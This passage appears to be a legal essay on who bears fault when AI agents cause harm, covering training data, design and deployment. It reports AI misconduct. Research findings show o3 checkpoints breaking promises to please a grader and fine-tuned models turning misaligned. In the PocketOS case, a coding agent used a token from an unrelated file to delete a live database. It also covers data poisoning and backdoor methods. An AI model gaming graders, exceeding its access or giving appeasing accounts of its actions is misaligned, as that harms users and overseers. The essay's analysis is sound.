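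In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone, which often included 666 and 911. Misaligned answers appeared again, especially when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. A company that buys data produced by another model could inherit a problem that is hard to see in the data. Most of these tests measured what models wrote in conversation, though, and a model that writes hostile answers will not necessarily delete files when it has tools.

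*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a survey in which experts also failed to predict the effect. A company that fine-tuned a model on flawed code before 2025 could use that survey to argue that the wider damage was unforeseeable. The argument is much weaker for a company that does so now. It is also weak if the harm was insecure code, which anyone could have expected from insecure examples.

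### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, introduced in the first section, shows how feedback can go wrong without any false document or hostile outsider. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update's training used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

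An agent could learn a similar lesson from ratings. A user may give a high rating to a cheerful report that the database is clean, then discover a week later that customer records are missing. Training on that rating would reward the report without accounting for the lost records.

OpenAI suspected that the problem came from a combination of individually promising changes, which is hard to test for in advance. Testing the one combination a developer releases is a much smaller burden than testing every possible one. Four changes can combine in 11 ways if at least two are present, and a developer could reasonably object to testing them all. Some testers reportedly felt before the release that the model was slightly off. If so, a court would have to decide whether a careful company would have delayed the update for more tests. Discounting that warning could also raise the company's share of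 fault, since awareness of a risk counts in apportionment.

More troublingly, reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue whatever it expects the grader to reward, even against the wishes of its users or developer. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed about the grader. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

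The test used two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the later version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate experiment on coding style, training another model to cheat on its tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

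Both o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the product that OpenAI sold. But they do show that a developer cannot conclude from good scores alone that training taught the intended goal. If a grader checks only whether a job is marked complete, a model that has learned to satisfy graders may mark it complete without doing the work.

### A manufacturing defect or a design choice?

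The distinction between manufacturing and design defects, introduced in the first section, matters for training data. A developer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all possible care, while a design claim usually depends on whether a safer alternative was reasonable.

Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. This depends on how the product is defined. A broad definition includes the training process, which makes the choice of data part of the design. But if the product is only the finished model, meaning the parameters and calculations that turn an input into an output, then inadequate training data is like defective steel used in a factory.

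Herbosch argues on economic grounds that developers should generally pay for the harm their agents cause, because they would then improve the agents and warn customers properly. An exception is when a deployer knowingly accepted the risk. Current law treats most bad outputs as design defects, so the developer escapes liability if it acted reasonably, and the loss often stays with the victim or deployer. Treating poor data as a manufacturing defect would make developers strictly liable in many of these cases.

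Herbosch calls the case for this classification "compelling" in the article's summary but is more tentative in the detailed discussion, saying only that flawed data "might" qualify. Herbosch adds that the answer probably depends on circumstances such as who did most of the training, and that no established case law supports the idea.

Flaws in training data are hard to treat as manufacturing defects, mainly because a manufacturing defect requires a departure from a plan. Courts usually find one by comparing the bad unit with good ones, but every copy of a model has the same parameters. If a developer trains its invoice agent only on American invoices to save money, it gets the model it planned, so the choice of data looks like a design decision. Herbosch's own discussion of design defects supports this reading, since it includes different training data among the alternatives a plaintiff might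 propose.

The manufacturing label fits better when the data was not what the developer meant to use. A bad batch of steel can spoil a whole production run without becoming part of the design. It therefore makes more sense to classify each data problem separately than to give all training data one label:

| Data problem | Did the data depart from the plan? | Label that fits better |
|---|---|---|
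| Only American invoices, chosen to save money | No | Design defect |
| Wrong labels in a batch that the supplier had promised to verify | Yes | Manufacturing defect |
| A poisoned comment that gets past the filters | Yes, if the plan was to exclude hostile text | Manufacturing defect, but open to dispute |
| Insecure code chosen for fine-tuning | No, even if the wider effect was a surprise | Design defect |
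| A reward based on users' immediate ratings | No | Design defect |
| A bug that makes the grader score failures as successes | Yes | Manufacturing defect |

The poisoning row is the least certain. Herbosch's analysis excludes vulnerability to hacking and unsafe data sets. A developer could also argue that its plan was to use whatever passed its filters, in which case the poisoned comment complied with the plan. This is a weakness in the test, because a developer that specified exactly what its data should contain would be easier to sue than one that kept its plan vague. A court could reduce the advantage of vagueness by treating the lack of a clear specification as evidence of negligence.

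Whether a training data error is classed as a manufacturing defect or a design defect can decide the case. Suppose an agent orders medicines for hospitals, and a supplier's training data gave one drug's doses in milligrams instead of micrograms. A patient receives an overdose and suffers a $10 million injury. Checking the units would have cost the developer $200,000 and lowered the chance of such an injury by one percentage point. The Learned Hand test, a cost-benefit rule for negligence that resembles the test for design defects, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Here the check would have prevented only $100,000 of expected harm (1% of $10 million), so skipping it was arguably reasonable, and a design claim based on the missing check would probably fail. A manufacturing claim could still succeed if the patient proved that the wrong units caused the overdose.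 If the check had lowered the risk by three percentage points, it would have prevented $300,000 of expected harm, and the design claim would be much stronger.

The label will make no difference in many agent cases, because product liability does not cover purely economic loss. A company whose agent paid an invoice a month early would have to sue in contract or, where the courts allow it, in negligence.

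### What a careful company would do with its data

Herbosch expects the law to hold AI developers to a high professional standard, although courts have hesitated to hold programmers to one. The experiments suggest questions a court might ask.

A careful company would know where its data came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) covers the use of datasheets, which record a data set's origin, contents and known gaps. Souly and colleagues observe that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors whom an attacker could infiltrate, so it deserves particular scrutiny.

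Developers need to filter training data, but how they filter matters. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed about 94% of the pages carrying planted comments, but they removed ordinary comments at a similar rate because they screened for poor writing and foreign languages, not malice. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. A plaintiff might say that the developer should have removed comment sections, since only 3.4% of the sampled pages had any. The developer could answer that comments teach a model how people argue and ask questions.

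A developer may fail to find a backdoor without being careless, because ordinary tests may never include the trigger. It is easier to check whether narrow fine-tuning has caused bad behaviour in other areas. Betley and colleagues used eight main questions on general subjects, and the effect was stronger when the questions had the format of the training examples. A company could run a similar test in an afternoon, so it would be hard to justify skipping it before giving a fine-tuned model access to a payment account.

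If a developer records each change to its data and reward signals, its engineers may be able to find out which change caused a later failure. The developer or a victim may also be able to use the records as evidence of whether the developer took care.

### Supplier, developer, fine-tuning company and poisoner

Suppose a data supplier promises that experts have checked its labels but skips the check, and a model developer uses the labels without checking a sample. Both may be at fault. The supplier made the error and was best placed to prevent it, so it should probably bear the larger share of fault. The developer's share should grow if a small sample would have exposed the problem, or if the developer knew that the labels would guide an agent with dangerous tools. A supplier that sold the data for research and warned against other uses would have a much better defence.

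Fine-tuning moves responsibility towards the company that does it. In the insecure-code experiment, 6,000 examples that the model developer had not chosen raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 20%. The fine-tuning company might reply that OpenAI's earlier training had left the model fragile. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, and this weakens the case for blaming a particular developer's assistant training. A model developer that sells fine-tuning as a service may still be able to screen its customers' data, and it can certainly warn them. If it knows about the effect and does neither, it could deserve a share of the responsibility.

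A deliberate poisoner is the most blameworthy party and often the hardest to find. In the comment attack, the website's owner decides who can post, a crawling organisation or the developer decides which pages to copy, and the developer filters them. A court is unlikely to put much fault on a newspaper for allowing readers to comment, because the newspaper had no part in the model and little reason to expect this kind of harm. The developer, by contrast, chose to train on strangers' writing and profits from the result. If it ignored known methods of attack, it could be liable alongside the poisoner. The rules in the previous section would then determine whether it also had to pay the poisoner's share.

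### Tracing behaviour back to the data

The most direct way to prove that bad data caused the harm is to train the model again without that data and compare the results. Betley and colleagues did this when they replaced the insecure code with secure code, and the misaligned answers disappeared. An expert witness could repeat a fine-tuning run of that size at modest cost if the starting model and the examples were still available. Pretraining a leading model again would cost far more than most claims are worth. A single repetition might also be inconclusive, because results vary by chance. Souly and colleagues trained every combination of model and data three times.

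Estimating the influence of individual examples takes less computation. These methods approximate how an output would change if a given example had counted for slightly less in training, without retraining the model. The estimates can be misleading when many documents act together. If five attackers each plant 100 documents and 250 are enough to create a backdoor, removing any one attacker's documents leaves 400, and the backdoor would still work. Under a strict "but for" test, none of the five would be held responsible. American courts can relax that test when there are more than enough causes to produce the harm.

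A successful retraining experiment shows only how often the model fails, while a lawsuit concerns one failure. Civil courts ask whether the defect more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of tasks when trained on sound data and 8% when trained on bad data. Then the bad data accounts for three of every eight errors (37.5%), and a victim with no other evidence would lose. If the error rate with bad data were 12%, it would account for seven of every twelve (58%), and the victim could win. So without other evidence, a victim generally has to show that the bad data more than doubled the error rate. The insecure-code result easily meets this standard because the original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

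Herbosch discusses two ways to help victims who cannot prove that a company's fault caused their harm. Under the "loss of chance" doctrine, a court can compensate for the added risk, which in the first example might mean 37.5% of the damages. American courts mostly confine this doctrine to medical malpractice. The European Union once proposed shifting the burden of proof in AI cases, which would have required the company to show that its fault did not cause the harm.

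Finding the cause is difficult even for a developer with all the records. In 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the company compared training outputs with and without such words and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The habit was strongest in a "Nerdy" personality setting but had spread beyond it. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. By then, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had already started training GPT-5.5, and employees noticed the same habit when they tested that model.

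OpenAI could search for a distinctive word and examine its own reward scores. The owner of a deleted database can do neither, because nothing in a delete command shows which training example led to it, and the training records belong to the developer. A victim will therefore seldom be able to trace an agent's action to particular data, unless the suspect data came from a small fine-tuning set or the developer has already investigated the failure.

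## When is a design choice the source of fault?

A victim who cannot trace a deletion to the training data may still be able to show that the product should have required approval before deleting anything. Design is usually easier to examine than data, because an expert can check which actions need approval and test what happens when a setting changes.

### What counts as design

Training methods are part of an agent's design, but many disputes will concern what the developer builds around the model, such as the system prompt and scaffolding. Default permissions matter too, because many customers never change them.

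Other design features protect the user at different moments. A spending limit caps the loss when nobody is watching, a confirmation step lets a person stop an action before it happens, and an undo function repairs the damage afterwards. Showing uncertainty can direct the user's attention to the items that need checking, such as the six "duplicate" customers whose addresses differ.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case from the New York Times that shows why a developer may need more than one of these safeguards. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A spending limit or a confirmation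 step could have prevented the commitment. An undo function would have helped little, because the organisers already had the agent's acceptance.

Some agents that write and run software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already have controls like these and can require approval before they run commands or use the network. Yao points out that such controls are designed for technical risks, which may not match the legal ones. For example, a network request might look up a train time or accept a contract.

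### The change to Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X, including one about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Nobody had retrained the model, but according to xAI, someone had bypassed the company's code review and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, telling the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

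If that account is right, the bot departed from its intended design, which sounds more like a manufacturing defect. But a plaintiff could also criticise xAI's controls, which let one person's edit reach a public product without anyone else's approval. xAI promised afterwards to require review of every prompt change, to publish its prompts and to monitor the bot around the clock. US federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later improvements to prove that the earlier design was defective, but they may allow such evidence to prove that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that.

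The replies caused no obvious loss that a court would compensate. If an agent had a payment account, a similar edit to its system prompt could cost its users money within minutes.

### How courts test a design

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes California's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An office manager who is used to a recycle bin would probably not expect "clean up the duplicates" to erase customer records permanently. Under the risk-benefit test, which most states call the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its benefits don't outweigh its risks, taking into account whether a safer alternative was available and feasible and what it would have cost.

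Many states require the plaintiff to propose an alternative design. Under the Restatement on products liability, omitting that alternative must also have made the product "not reasonably safe". In California, by contrast, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

The law firm McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) argues that, with adaptive software, a "safer" algorithm may simply be a less effective one. If a developer trains a model to be more cautious, the model may also refuse legitimate work, and nobody can be sure in advance how much. A plaintiff avoids much of this difficulty by criticising the scaffolding instead. Adding a confirmation step does not change the model, so the parties can argue about a specific burden.

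### Must an agent ask before deleting data?

Suppose a developer sells an agent for cleaning customer databases, and the agent deletes records as soon as the model classifies them as duplicates. The agent has 1,000 business customers, each running 50 deletion jobs a year. One job in 5,000 destroys records the customer needed, at an average loss of $40,000. That makes ten bad deletions and $400,000 in losses a year. These figures and the ones below are invented, but a court would need estimates of the same kind.

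The plaintiff proposes that the agent list the records and wait for approval. If reading the list takes 36 seconds of an employee's time at $50 an hour, each request costs 50 cents, or $25,000 a year for all 50,000 jobs. Delays add to the cost, because an agent that works overnight may wait until morning for an answer. If one request in ten causes a delay that costs $5, that adds another $25,000. The confirmation step therefore costs about $50,000 a year and has to prevent at least one bad deletion in eight to be worthwhile.

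Whether it does so depends on how carefully people read. A manager who has approved 200 correct lists may approve the next one without reading it. The table compares careful and careless users, then two other designs.

| Change to the design | Yearly cost | Yearly loss prevented |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ask before each deletion; users catch 80% of mistakes | $50,000 | $320,000 |
| Ask before each deletion; users catch 20% of mistakes | up to $50,000 | $80,000 |
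| Ask before every action, at 20 actions a job | $500,000, plus delays | at most $400,000 |
| Keep deleted records for 30 days; customers recover 90% of losses | $30,000 | $360,000 |

An agent designed to ask the user before each deletion passes the test even when most users are careless. Requiring it to ask before every action fails, because the time careful users spent reviewing requests would be worth more than the harm they could prevent. If they clicked through the requests quickly, they would lose less time but also prevent less harm. A plaintiff therefore does better to propose a confirmation step for a few dangerous actions than to demand constant supervision.

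Keeping the deleted records is the best option here, and it weakens the case for a confirmation step. With an undo function, only $40,000 of yearly losses remain. Adding a confirmation step would cost $50,000 and prevent just $32,000 of those losses, even with careful users. A developer that offers a reliable undo function could therefore reasonably let its agent delete without asking, but this would be hard to defend if deletions were permanent.

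The plaintiff also has to prove that the alternative design would probably have prevented this particular loss. If users catch only 20% of mistakes, the missing confirmation step makes the design defective on the figures above, but a plaintiff with no other evidence would lose on causation. The plaintiff would need evidence specific to the case, such as a record of the manager rejecting earlier lists. Causation is much easier to prove for a missing undo function, since it would have recovered 90% of the losses.

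An undo function cannot recall an email, reverse an attack on a stranger's computer or reliably get money back from a supplier. It may also conflict with privacy law when a customer has asked a company to erase personal data. A confirmation step is more valuable in such cases because the action may be impossible to undo.

The calculation is still useful if the loss is purely economic and the victim has to sue in negligence, because the Learned Hand test uses the same comparison.

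### Is an agent a product?

Strict liability for a defect applies only to products. The best-known ruling on whether AI software is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company's app, Character.AI, let people talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, used the app and died by suicide. Character Technologies argued that the app was a service.

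In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. McGuireWoods reports that she treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore pursue complaints about design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. On Garcia's account, those design choices made possible the conversations that may have done the harm. The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

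The claim against Google could also continue. Garcia alleged that Google supplied technology for the app and took a substantial part in building its models into it. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker helps integrate it in a way that makes the finished product defective. By the same reasoning, a model developer that only sells access to a sound model would have a better defence than one whose engineers help fit the model to a particular agent.

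The ruling is weaker as a precedent than its fame suggests. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so nobody has proved that the app was defective. In July 2025 the court declined to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this suit and those of several other families. The court then dismissed the case, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) says that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case. No appeals court had ruled on the product question.

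Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, Dupré reported in October (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). When an app maker is bankrupt, a victim with a new claim may find that only the supplier of the underlying technology is worth suing.

Courts applying California law have disagreed about whether other software is a product. SCOCAblog contrasts two cases. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the court held that social media platforms were services because nobody can touch them, and it dismissed the product claims. In *Neville v. Snap*, which concerned minors who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, the judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed. Two California courts treated the Uber app as part of a transport service, while a federal court held that it was a product.

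The same argument continues over ChatGPT. In the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California judge ordered that a group of suits against OpenAI be coordinated. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, let alone a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

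An agent that acts through tools should be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot. Judge Conway separated the app from the ideas it expressed, but a delete command expresses no idea, and the harm comes from what the software did to the database. A mass-market agent that works the same way for every buyer is especially likely to count as a product. An agent that consultants configure for one company's needs looks more like a service.

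A case about design can continue in negligence after the product claims fail. In *K.G.M.*, the court removed the product claims, but a jury in March 2026 still found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features.

### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Neither the product tests nor negligence gives developers a list of what to build. Yao, a researcher at Stanford University, offers one in the "Reasonable Agent" standard, a proposal that no court has adopted. An agent would meet it by having four things:

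1. Confirmation gates. Before any high-risk act, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for approval. Spending caps and previews serve the same purpose.
2. Disclosure of uncertainty. When a person might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the screen shows its sources, how confident the system is and where its training data was thin.
3. Checks during a long task. The agent periodically checks that its work still matches the user's goals. It might do this by asking for permission again, having a separate program evaluate its progress, or stopping after a set number of tool calls.
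4. Preserved logs. The company that controls the recording keeps prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions in a form that reveals tampering.

The list draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. Two people painting a house together fit their plans to each other's, respond to each other's actions, and know that they share the project. Software can appear to cooperate in this way without doing so. A confirmation gate ensures that the risky step is part of the user's plan, and the checks during a task show whether the agent is still following that plan.

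Yao argues that judges and juries could check whether a product has these features without statistically evaluating the model's outputs, which is the main advantage for courts. This holds for a product with no confirmation gate, but less so for one that shows a box reading "Proceed with cleanup?" and hides the list of customers behind a link. A court could see that this gate exists, but would still need evidence of whether people using it notice mistakes.

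Displaying uncertainty well is harder than adding an approval box. A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate, meaning that about 90 of every 100 answers marked "90% sure" are right. A product developer that buys its model from another company also has little way of knowing where the training data was sparse unless the model developer shares that information, which it may regard as a trade secret.

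Checks during a long task can be disruptive for the users who benefit most from agents, such as someone who starts an overnight job and finds in the morning that it stopped after ten minutes to ask a question. Yao concedes that these checks are burdensome and imperfect, and asks only for proportionate ones at points of foreseeable high risk. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard as a whole. Users may get used to the checks or find displays of uncertainty overwhelming.

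The standard therefore depends heavily on which acts count as high-risk. Yao's definition covers acts that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. Read literally, it would cover almost every email, since an email reaches another person, cannot be recalled and may form a contract. Yao's test for classifying a harmful step uses a different list, which leaves out significant money and adds acts outside the user's ordinary environment. A developer trying to comply would need to know which list applies.

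A developer could replace these categories with limits that software can check, such as payments over $200, deletions of more than 50 records or messages to people outside the company. But an agent could delete 1,000 records in 25 batches of 40 without reaching the limit, so the limits have to cover the whole task as well as each step. They also need to reflect how much an act could harm someone else. For example, an agent's blog post is easy to take down, but a false accusation in it may already have spread.

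Some users will prefer to switch the gates off. Yao would assign them a larger share of the fault if that choice was informed and specific, but would not excuse the developer from everything that follows. Allowing an agent to "send replies autonomously" should not count as permission to invent damaging claims about a stranger. This limit is sensible because the stranger never agreed to the setting.

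Logging differs from the other three requirements because a missing log does not cause data to be deleted, so a victim would struggle to show that better records would have prevented the harm. Yao would let courts treat poor logging as evidence of a defective design, and in some cases require the company that controlled the logs to disprove the victim's account. Requiring the company to disprove the account is easier to fit into existing law, since courts can already draw conclusions against a party that destroys evidence.

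Yao's four requirements would be most useful to a court as a list of alternatives to consider. A developer that left one out would have to explain why, and the deletion example shows that it may have a good reason. If the court treated the list as a fixed minimum, it would fault a developer for omitting a gate even when the agent had a reliable undo function and hardly needed the gate.

### When a warning is enough

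Warnings are much cheaper than safer designs, so developers have an incentive to rely on them. Under the usual American rule, a company should remove a danger where it reasonably can and warn about the danger that remains. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*, a Texas case from 1998, a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a label on the tyre warning that this could kill, and the tyre exploded. The state supreme court still upheld the manufacturer's liability because a safer design was available. Some courts have been more willing to assume that people will read and obey a clear warning.

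Under the Texas approach, telling customers in the manual to keep backups would not replace a $30,000 undo function that prevents $360,000 in losses. A warning is more likely to be enough when the safer design would defeat the product's purpose. A tool for permanently erasing personal data cannot keep the data for 30 days, so a clear notice that deletion is final may be all a developer can reasonably add. Warnings can also be appropriate when no complete technical solution exists. For example, developers cannot yet block every prompt injection, so they can reasonably limit the agent's access and tell users about the remaining risk.

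A warning is only useful to someone who sees it in time and can act on it. Companies often put theirs in the terms of service. According to *the warning label*, in the newsletter scenarica, OpenAI answered the *Winters* lawsuit partly by pointing to terms that tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance. General terms that users accepted months earlier are a much weaker warning than a message that appears just before an agent deletes 40 customers' records and names those customers. Neither would protect a stranger whose computers an agent attacks, because the stranger sees no warning.

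Warnings work better when they go to a professional. A drug company can often satisfy its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, and Yao suggests a similar rule for AI tools that give lawyers or clinicians adequate information about sources and uncertainty. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, would likewise hold a doctor responsible for relying on a tool despite knowing its error rate. But Herbosch adds that shifting responsibility to users makes little sense when a system is too complex for them to understand its risks. McGuireWoods notes that the rule for doctors does not protect platforms marketed directly to minors.

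A user who knows the risk may not bear all the fault. A Florida jury put a third of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla, even though the driver knew he was supposed to watch the road.

The duty to warn may also continue after the sale. McGuireWoods argues that because companies update software continuously, courts could plausibly require them to add warnings and safety features as evidence of harm accumulates. An agent's developer can often add a confirmation step to every copy overnight, while a carmaker has to recall thousands of vehicles to fix a design. If the developer only sends a warning email after the first few customers report missing records, it will find it hard to argue that the safer design was too expensive.

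## When does the setting in which the agent was deployed carry the fault?

A developer can build safeguards into an agent, but the deployer decides what the agent can access. A mistake that only breaks a test program at one company can wipe the customer database at another if someone there left a password with broad access in a file.

### What a deployer decides

Some of the deployer's decisions limit how much damage a mistake can do. The deployer chooses which credentials (the passwords and digital keys that prove a right to act) the agent holds or could find. It also chooses where to keep backups and whether the agent works on the live system or in a staging environment, a copy where programmers try out changes before customers see them. In November 2026 the law professor William Baude asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes.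 According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept old versions where Claude could not reach them.

A test copy protects the real files only if the two are separate. Cross also describes a user who told Claude Code to change only a test copy and lost about 48,000 real files, because a Windows feature that links folders had left the two connected. Poor separation can also endanger strangers, as in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which is the subject of a lawsuit that Farrell (2026) reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*.

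The deployer also decides whose emails and web pages the agent reads, which actions a person must approve, what kind of work the agent does, and how to respond to warnings. These decisions affect how often the agent goes wrong and whether anybody notices. If a bookkeeping firm sees its agent pay the wrong supplier and leaves it running, a second wrong payment will be much harder to excuse.

Security engineers recommend "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Many small companies ignore this advice, but a deployer cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry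 can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 it lost its production database, the one its customers were using, in nine seconds. The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

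PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. This required a token, a digital key to Railway's API, through which programs send Railway commands. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.

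The agent used the token to send one command deleting the volume that held the live data, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume, so those were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. He had alerted two Railway executives on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway restored the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's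 entire database*. If so, Railway could have prevented most of the disruption by getting the request to the right person on Friday.

Almost every link in the chain had more than one party who could have broken it:

| Link in the chain | Who could have prevented it, and how |
|---|---|
| A token for managing domains could also delete databases | Railway, by limiting tokens to particular operations; PocketOS, by checking what the token allowed |
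| The token was in a file the agent could read | PocketOS, by storing it elsewhere or restricting the agent's access to files |
| The agent tried to solve a credential problem by deleting storage | Anthropic, through training; Cursor, through its instructions and controls |
| The command went out without a person's approval | Cursor, by blocking it or requiring approval; PocketOS, if it had switched approval off |
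| Railway deleted the volume immediately | Railway, by delaying deletions |
| The backups disappeared with the data | Railway, by storing them separately; PocketOS, by keeping a recent copy with another company |
| The rental firms had to work without records | Railway, by restoring the data sooner; PocketOS, by exporting upcoming bookings each day |

Crane does not mention whether PocketOS had let the agent run commands without approval, which is one of the first things a court would want to know.

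Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not, so every token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that a token could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS had used the broadest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

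Railway and Crane may both be partly right. Railway's narrower tokens limited where a command would work, while Crane wanted to limit which commands would work. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token confined to that service might still have let the agent delete its database. In that case, choosing the broad token would have made no difference, and the stronger criticism of PocketOS would be that it left any token that could delete the database where the agent could find it.

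The best evidence against Railway is that it already had the safeguard its API lacked. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway had working code for delayed deletion, which Abdelwahab had explained in an earlier engineering post. Railway also knew about the gap. When another customer asked it to restore a volume lost around 13 April, an employee replied on the support forum, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that API deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API within days of the PocketOS deletion, which shows that the change was feasible.

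Railway could answer that it had described the immediate deletion in its documentation, and that customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out their commands. It would have more trouble claiming that it did not expect AI agents to use its service, because the day before the deletion it had been promoting a new way for them to connect.

Crane complains that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" to stop commands that could damage production systems, and that they did not stop this one. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement about the incident from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such text comes from patterns in the training data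 and the conversation, and that agents can write what appeases the user. The list is therefore poor evidence of why the agent sent the command.

Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that many people online blamed Crane. Crane's own post partly supports them. It lists earlier cases in which Cursor had ignored instructions, including one in December 2025 that a Cursor employee attributed to a critical bug. The list helps show that Cursor knew of the danger, but if Crane also knew of it before April, his company's share of the fault should rise. Similar accidents had also made the news. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had wiped a live database during a declared freeze on changes, and Fortune (2026) reported that an engineer's coding agent had destroyed a website's live systems about a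 month before the PocketOS deletion.

PocketOS is most open to blame for its backups. A nightly copy kept with another company would have limited the loss to a day's bookings, whatever the agent, Cursor or Railway did. The lack of one would reduce what PocketOS could recover from its suppliers, but it should not reduce the claims of the rental firms, which had no say in these arrangements. The firms' losses were economic, however, and their claims would depend heavily on their contracts with PocketOS.

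### Agents of Chaos

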